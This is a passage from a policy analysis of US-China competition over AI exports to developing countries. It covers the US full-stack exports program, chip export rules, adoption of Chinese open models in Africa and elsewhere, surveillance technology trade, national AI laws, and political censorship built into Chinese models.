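The main criticism of the program's design is that it may reward companies for sales they would have made anyway. Winter-Levy and Tawil made this argument in June 2026, citing the South Korean data center. South Korea is a close ally with a strong technology industry, and American companies were already selling there. Winter-Levy and Tawil want the Commerce Department to ask each company what is blocking a deal and how the government could remove the obstacle.

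The Salesforce package raises the same doubt, because Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. It's hard to see how anyone could tell which of its future contracts resulted from the program. GPPi adds that officials could claim such deals as political victories whether or not they had helped win them.

In its call for proposals, the Commerce Department favors markets with proven demand where American help could "materially influence" a choice between US technology and that of a country such as China. This is close to the test Winter-Levy and Tawil want. But the department also kept the right to approve packages for any foreign market, so the test does little to constrain its decisions.

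A stricter test would have a drawback, as Winter-Levy and Tawil admit. The deals that most need government help are also the most likely to fail as businesses, and the countries most open to Chinese offers are the ones that most want to keep both American and Chinese suppliers. If the program backed only such deals, Washington would have to accept a few expensive failures, which are difficult to defend to Congress.

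Several critics say the program should start by naming priority countries. CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025) calls for concentrating money on "swing markets", where private companies are likely to invest less than US interests would justify. Lu and Winter-Levy suggested Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Nigeria. Omaar also favored Kenya and Nigeria, which have growing technology sectors but lack capital and computing power. In October 2025, Commerce asked the public which countries to prioritize, but it then published no list. It may have had diplomatic reasons, since a list would offend the countries left off it and make the others look like prizes. Companies still need some idea of where the government will help them, which officials could give them privately.

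Commerce has made the program more flexible. The phase that opened on November 30 lets companies offer separate parts of the stack, as CNAS wanted. But the government may not have enough people to run the program. CNAS warned in December 2025 that the government's capacity was "strained", and officials now have to promote 33 packages while reviewing single deals.

### Buyers who don't want to depend on Washington

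A foreign government may want American AI but not want to look dependent on the United States. Winter-Levy and Tawil cite the French government's Health Data Hub, which kept its data on Microsoft's cloud. Critics feared that the US government could gain access to the data, and after years of argument France moved to a domestic supplier. Microsoft had no US government endorsement for that contract, so a package that American diplomats present as part of a government menu could be even easier to criticize.

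Administration officials sometimes present the program as an answer to this worry. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios described it as "sharing a trusted, sovereign AI stack with the world." Less than three months later, Jacob Helberg attacked digital sovereignty, which is hard to square with that description. The program does let a country use a national champion or buy only some layers of the stack, but neither option guarantees that Washington will keep the service available.

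Omaar considered that guarantee essential. In August 2025 she warned that governments feared losing American AI overnight because of a political dispute or a change in US policy, and she proposed binding agreements to protect their access. The terms of the exports program include no similar protection.

### The June 2026 model withdrawal

Ten months later, some customers did lose access. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1.

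There was a serious security argument for acting quickly. Anthropic's Mythos model is very good at finding ways to break into computer systems. If its safeguards failed, a hostile actor could gain a real advantage against banks and infrastructure, according to an article in Lawfare, a national security publication.

The harm to trust came largely from how it acted. A legal commentary in Just Security called the breadth of the order "unprecedented". Axios reported that Daniel Remler of CNAS, a former State Department adviser, told a panel that month that the whole industry was "kind of frozen in place" while it waited for a more coherent policy. A published rule with clear conditions would at least let a foreign hospital or bank judge the risk before building on an American model.

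It's less clear how many customers American companies lost because of the episode. The European Union responded by stressing digital sovereignty. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, said his country wanted "strategic autonomy" but that it was "too early to tell" how such decisions would affect the spread of US technology. That same week, 35 countries signed a US-sponsored Declaration on AI Opportunity. Signing a declaration requires little of a government, but it suggests that the withdrawal hadn't made partners give up on Washington.

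### The November 2026 chip rule

On the day it named the 33 packages, Commerce also announced new limits on chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration published that rule in January 2025, and it would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide. CNAS (2025) noted that the plan had caused a backlash among US allies and partners. The Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, which was never enforced.

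The new rule has two parts that matter for developing countries. It requires a license for advanced chips going to any data center in the world that will supply a large amount of computing power to a company based in China or another country under the same restrictions. It also requires a license for these chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is a US-headquartered company that meets certain reporting requirements.

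Chips for an Indonesian company's data center near Jakarta now need an American license, but chips for a Microsoft data center there don't, provided Microsoft meets the reporting requirements. Either company would also need a license to rent a large amount of computing power to a Chinese AI developer.

The security case for controlling remote access is strong. A Chinese company already needed US permission to buy these chips, but it could rent them in another country and train the same model. The bureau fears that such models could help China's military, improve cyberattacks or speed up weapons development. It left out the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies because it sees no comparable threat in them.

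Licensing by country is harder to judge. The bureau calls the five countries a "higher-than-normal risk" for diversion, meaning chips sent there could reach buyers the United States wants to exclude. American companies may be easier to police, which would justify their exemption. But the exemption also gives them an advantage over every local competitor in countries where the exports program is supposed to make American technology welcome. Brazil and Indonesia are on Lu and Winter-Levy's list of priority markets, and Indonesia has joined WAICO. The bureau also says it may impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion.

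The Lawfare article objects more broadly that three years of chip controls did not stop Chinese models from catching up. This doesn't prove the controls failed, because Chinese developers might have caught up sooner without them. CNAS argues that the controls also help American exporters, because a China short of chips has few to sell abroad. On this view, restricting what China can buy supports the exports program, but sudden or uneven restrictions on other countries undermine it.

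Lu and Winter-Levy consider it an advantage of cloud computing that Washington can restrict a customer's access when necessary. Even if US policy were predictable, an Indonesian minister choosing a supplier could reasonably see this power as a reason to download a Chinese model instead.

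## How much Chinese AI do developing countries use, and do they adopt Chinese rules with it?

Developers in many developing countries now build on Chinese models, but most people there who visit chatbot websites still choose American ones. Some of these countries' governments have written AI laws, which draw more on Europe's rules than on China's.

### Counting Chinese AI

Users of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models about 2.045 billion times in the first part of 2026, compared with 418 million downloads for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). CCPIT is a Chinese trade-promotion body, but the count comes from Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported Alibaba's claim of more than 3 billion downloads, which also includes downloads from other websites,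 such as China's ModelScope.

Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one company's servers can fetch the same model thousands of times. Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 percent of downloads, according to Tencent Tech's *US Open Models Copy China's Homework*. Models that small mostly do narrow jobs, such as sorting or searching text. Download totals also don't show how many downloads came from the Global South.

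Adapted versions are better evidence because someone had to work to make them. More than 170,000 models had been derived from Qwen by the end of November 2026, according to Ifeng Tech's *Hugging Face Report: Chinese Models Lead Global Open-Source AI* (2026). Google's models had 82,506 derivatives that summer, according to Constellation Research.

OpenRouter lets developers send requests to more than 400 AI models and counts the tokens, or small pieces of text, that they read and write. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Chinese models processed 86.74 trillion tokens in the week of October 5 to 11, while US models processed 18.97 trillion. The total was 172 trillion, so nearly 40 percent isn't attributed to either country. The figures also exclude what companies buy directly from OpenAI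 or Anthropic, and OpenRouter probably attracts developers looking for low prices.

Ordinary users, by contrast, mostly visit American chatbots. *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets* (Wang and Siler-Evans 2026), a study for the US research organization RAND, estimated visits to 20 American and Chinese chatbot websites. The Chinese share rose from 3 to 13 percent in the two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, but American services still had about 93 percent of visits that August. Chinese services passed 20 percent in only 11 countries, and they gained most in developing countries and those with close ties to China. *LLM Market Share* (Ermut, updated October 2026) estimates that American services get 90 to 95 percent of visits. Web traffic doesn't include use of models that people download and run themselves, as Conversable Economist (2026) points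 out.

Microsoft, which competes with DeepSeek, has published the most useful regional comparison. Its *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that people in Africa used DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions. It puts DeepSeek's market share at 56 percent in Belarus, 49 percent in Cuba and 43 percent in Russia. US services face restrictions in such places, so these shares are weak evidence of what people would choose freely. Microsoft based the estimates on its own usage data, adjusted for differences between countries.

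Most people in developing countries use neither American nor Chinese AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 16.2 percent of working-age people in the Global South used generative AI, compared with 28.8 percent in the Global North, according to Microsoft figures reported in ITHome's *Microsoft Report: Global AI Adoption Reaches 18.8%* (2026). The gap had grown by about two percentage points since late 2025. Washington and Beijing are therefore competing mainly for people who haven't started using AI.

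Cloud contracts, where dependence is most likely, are much harder to count. Brookings cites Huawei's 2023 announcement that it would invest $430 million in African AI infrastructure over five years. That figure comes from the seller and doesn't show how many ministries now keep their records on Huawei's servers.

### Why African developers choose Chinese models

*China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026), a November article for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that African developers choose models based on affordability, access and agency. According to the article, they want models they can afford and adapt, regardless of which country has the most advanced one.

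Sentai Simons, a Kenyan entrepreneur, used about a million legal files to adapt a Chinese model for JibuDocs, which turns paper records into a searchable database. He spent about $25,000 and said that a commercial service such as Anthropic's Claude would have cost over $1 million, according to Xinhua's *Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions* (2026). Xinhua is China's state news agency and has an interest in this story, and the comparison is Simons's own. But even if he overestimated Claude's cost tenfold, the Chinese model still cost about a quarter as much.

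Access depends partly on practical matters, such as whether a user needs a foreign credit card. Microsoft's report notes that DeepSeek's chatbot is free, while Western services often require a card or a paid upgrade. A former adviser at Amazon's cloud business said that some American companies make developers go through a long review to join their programs, while Chinese companies offer support more readily. The adviser's comments appear in *Chinese AI Models Win Favor in the African Market* (Zhang, 2026), a Chinese state newspaper article that draws partly on New York Times reporting.

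Agency means control over the technology. Lawrence Nderu, a Kenyan computing researcher, told China Daily (2026) that African teams can reduce their dependence by running open-weight models on local systems. Zhang wrote that some developers compared using an American model to renting a house and using a Chinese one to owning a home.

Munga warns against reading these decisions as support for China. The developer of Sunflower, a Ugandan system that gives farmers weather information and advice in local languages, built it on Qwen. The developer chose Gemma, Google's open-weight model, for newer work. Gemma's smaller versions cost about the same to train, need less computing power, fit on phones and can learn speech as well as text, which helps where many people can't read.

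The switch to Gemma is good evidence against dependence at the model layer, though it comes from a single developer. Chinese models are also popular in South Korea, a rich US ally, and few people would conclude from this that the country is adopting Chinese rules. From January to August 2026, South Korean developers published 1,845 models on Hugging Face and based 49.3 percent of them on Chinese models, up from 22 percent in 2025 (Ma 2026, *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases*).

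Dependence is more plausible for the layers around the model. DFRLab's *AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road* (2026) argues that a buyer of one Chinese layer has more reason to buy the next, because the two work together. Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) describes the strategy as "Give the weights away, sell the stack around it, own the dependency." Sunflower's developer didn't follow this path. Kenya's mobile payment system M-Pesa runs on Huawei technology, according to Zhang, and replacing that would be a much bigger job.

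China could also stop giving its best models away. Its officials have reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether to let foreigners download the companies' model weights, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). The Wire China reports that Alibaba already keeps its latest Qwen models closed. Developers could keep using the versions they had downloaded, but would have to buy later ones as a service or find another supplier.

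### Chinese models on American chips

American-owned data centers full of American chips now run Chinese models for customers around the world. The commentary *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, Feldgoise and Dohmen, 2026) explains that American companies rent data center capacity to inference providers, which run models and sell the output. At least 16 providers based outside China, including Amazon, offer DeepSeek's latest model.

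Chinese developers can make money from open-weight models, which aren't always free for large businesses. Moonshot requires companies that serve its Kimi K3 model and have more than $20 million in annual sales to negotiate terms with it.

The US exports program treats the AI stack as one piece and keeps Chinese models out of its full-stack packages, but customers who rent American computing power outside the program can run DeepSeek on it. Selling more American chips and cloud services could therefore help Chinese models spread. The new US chip rules limit how much computing power Chinese developers can rent, but Bresnick and his coauthors think the problem remains.

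If a Kenyan hospital used DeepSeek through Amazon, however, its records would go to Amazon's servers, and Washington would have more power over the hospital than Beijing would.

### The Beijing effect

The best-known theory behind the fear about Chinese rules comes from *The Beijing Effect* (2021), an article about data governance by legal scholars Matthew Erie and Thomas Streinz. The Beijing effect is the spread of Chinese rules or practices to other countries, especially through technology China supplies. The name plays on the "Brussels effect", the tendency of companies to follow European rules worldwide because they want to sell in Europe.

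Erie and Streinz attribute China's influence in other countries to a combination of "push" and "pull", and reject the simpler idea that China exports its political system along with its equipment. China pushes by promoting technical standards and by having its companies build and run networks and data centers abroad. The pull comes from the importing governments, which want Chinese infrastructure and may copy parts of China's approach to gain more control over data in their own territory.

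Governments' own demand makes the theory more convincing but harder to test. If a government buys Huawei's cloud and then requires companies to store data locally, China may have influenced it, or the government may have wanted local storage all along and chosen Huawei because the company would provide it. To tell which, researchers would need to know what officials planned before the purchase, or compare the government with similar ones that bought from someone else.

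### Surveillance technology

The strongest evidence linking Chinese AI to authoritarian government comes from facial recognition. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, covers 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, involving 36 exporting and 136 importing countries. Its data come from the sources for a 2019 Carnegie report and from the websites and news coverage of surveillance companies. China had 250 export deals and the United States had 215.

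The researchers compared trade in surveillance technology with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robots and genetics equipment, which helps separate demand for Chinese surveillance in particular from demand for Chinese goods in general. China's surveillance exports went disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies, but its other advanced exports did not. American surveillance exports showed no clear political pattern.

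These governments, unlike strong democracies, were also more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of political unrest. Beraja and colleagues found no rise in purchases before the unrest, which suggests that the unrest led to the purchases.

The purchases also coincided with a decline in the quality of political institutions, but that does not show that Chinese technology caused the decline. A president frightened by protests might buy cameras, arrest opponents and weaken the courts in the same year, and would have weakened the courts even without the cameras. The technology may make repression more effective, but a count of deals can't measure by how much, because a small pilot and a national system each count as one deal.

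This trade began well before the current competition over chatbots. AidData, a research lab at William & Mary, and RAND found 155 Chinese state-financed AI projects in 51 countries from 2000 to 2017, worth nearly $4.5 billion. Data centers and cables came first, then facial recognition and medical software, according to *AidData and RAND release new dataset, report on China's AI exports* (Solomon, 2023). Most of the recipients lacked strong data protection laws at the end of 2017. But China's AI projects were more likely than its other projects to go to countries with such laws, which doesn't fit the idea that Chinese AI mainly goes where the rules are weakest.

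### What Vietnam, Kazakhstan and Brazil borrowed

One way to check whether Chinese rules are spreading with Chinese technology is to look at new AI laws. Vietnam and Kazakhstan are good test cases because both have joined WAICO. The European Union's AI Act bans a few uses of AI and puts strict duties on others that it classes as high-risk. China's distinctive requirements are registration, official testing and political limits on what public chatbots produce.

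Vietnam passed its Law on Artificial Intelligence in December 2025. The law sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk and requires high-risk systems to pass a check before use, a structure close to Europe's. It also forbids using AI to make fake content that seriously threatens national security or public order. This ban seems closer to China's rules, but Vietnam was restricting online criticism of the state years before it had an AI law.

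Vietnam's 2018 Cybersecurity Law is a more plausible example of Chinese influence. Vietnam passed it a year after China's cybersecurity law took effect. It can require companies to store data in the country and remove banned content within a day of an official request. But Vietnam's Communist Party had its own reasons to want such powers, which is the pull that Erie and Streinz describe.

Kazakhstan's AI law, signed in November 2025, bans systems that manipulate people without their knowledge, exploit their vulnerabilities or score them on their social behavior. All three bans have close counterparts in the EU's AI Act. The ban on social scoring is notable because Western critics usually associate the practice with China.

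The AI bill that Brazil's Senate passed in December 2024 also follows the European approach. It bans some uses, requires impact assessments for high-risk systems, and gives people a right to an explanation and to human review of important decisions. It goes beyond the European model by requiring developers to pay copyright holders whose work they use in training. The bill does not include a Chinese-style political review of chatbots.

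Three texts are too few to settle the question for more than a hundred countries, and similar provisions don't prove that anyone copied them. Chinese influence could also enter through technical standards, like those China has announced with Laos and Cambodia, or through contracts that never go before a legislature. But Vietnam and Kazakhstan are authoritarian neighbors of China, where Chinese influence should be easiest to find, and their AI laws still look more European than Chinese.

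### Censorship inside the model

In *R1dacted* (2025), Naseh and colleagues tested the political refusals built into DeepSeek's R1, using questions on subjects politically sensitive in China that R1 refused to answer but other models answered. The refusals came from the model itself, so running it outside China did not remove them. The researchers also tested for the same refusals in smaller models trained on R1's output.

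Other Chinese models share DeepSeek's problem. In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to models from China and elsewhere. The Chinese models refused to answer more often and gave shorter answers when they did respond.

A skilled developer can undo much of this censorship. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer such questions, using material on about 300 censored topics. Perplexity said the model reasoned as well as before. A small company in Accra or Lima could download that version, but the company would have to know about the problem and might need to repeat the retraining for each new Chinese model.

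Some users in developing countries could well run into these refusals. According to Zhang, Nigerian developers are using Chinese models to build study tools for high-school students. A student could easily ask one of these tools about China in 1989.

### Governments that buy from several suppliers

Many governments would rather buy from both powers than choose one. According to Zhang, John Tanui, a senior official in Kenya's digital ministry, said that African countries want to use the strengths of American and Chinese technology. In *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary*, an October analysis for CSIS, Dhanani (2026) writes that India and the Gulf states are also expanding what they offer. A country that can get chips through one partner, models from another and training from a third is harder for any of them to pressure.

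Most developing countries still can't achieve full independence in AI. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, draws this conclusion from India and the United Arab Emirates, which have far more money or technical talent than most developing countries. But Joshi also argues that countries that can't build everything themselves don't have to depend on the United States or China.

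The two powers may make this balancing harder. In August 2026, Reuters saw a draft State Department letter warning dozens of countries that they could not join a US-led AI coalition if they also signed up to China's AI framework, according to the Global Times article *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026). By October, experts were saying that countries might not be able to choose freely for much longer, AsiaOne reported in *As the US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026).

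Kazakhstan has the most to lose from such a choice. It takes investment from both the US and China and is in a "very precarious spot", according to the Associated Press article *'Everyone is hedging.' As the U.S. and China divide the world* (2026). If the draft letter's terms covered WAICO, Kazakhstan's membership would exclude it from the American coalition, even though its AI law looks more like Europe's than China's.
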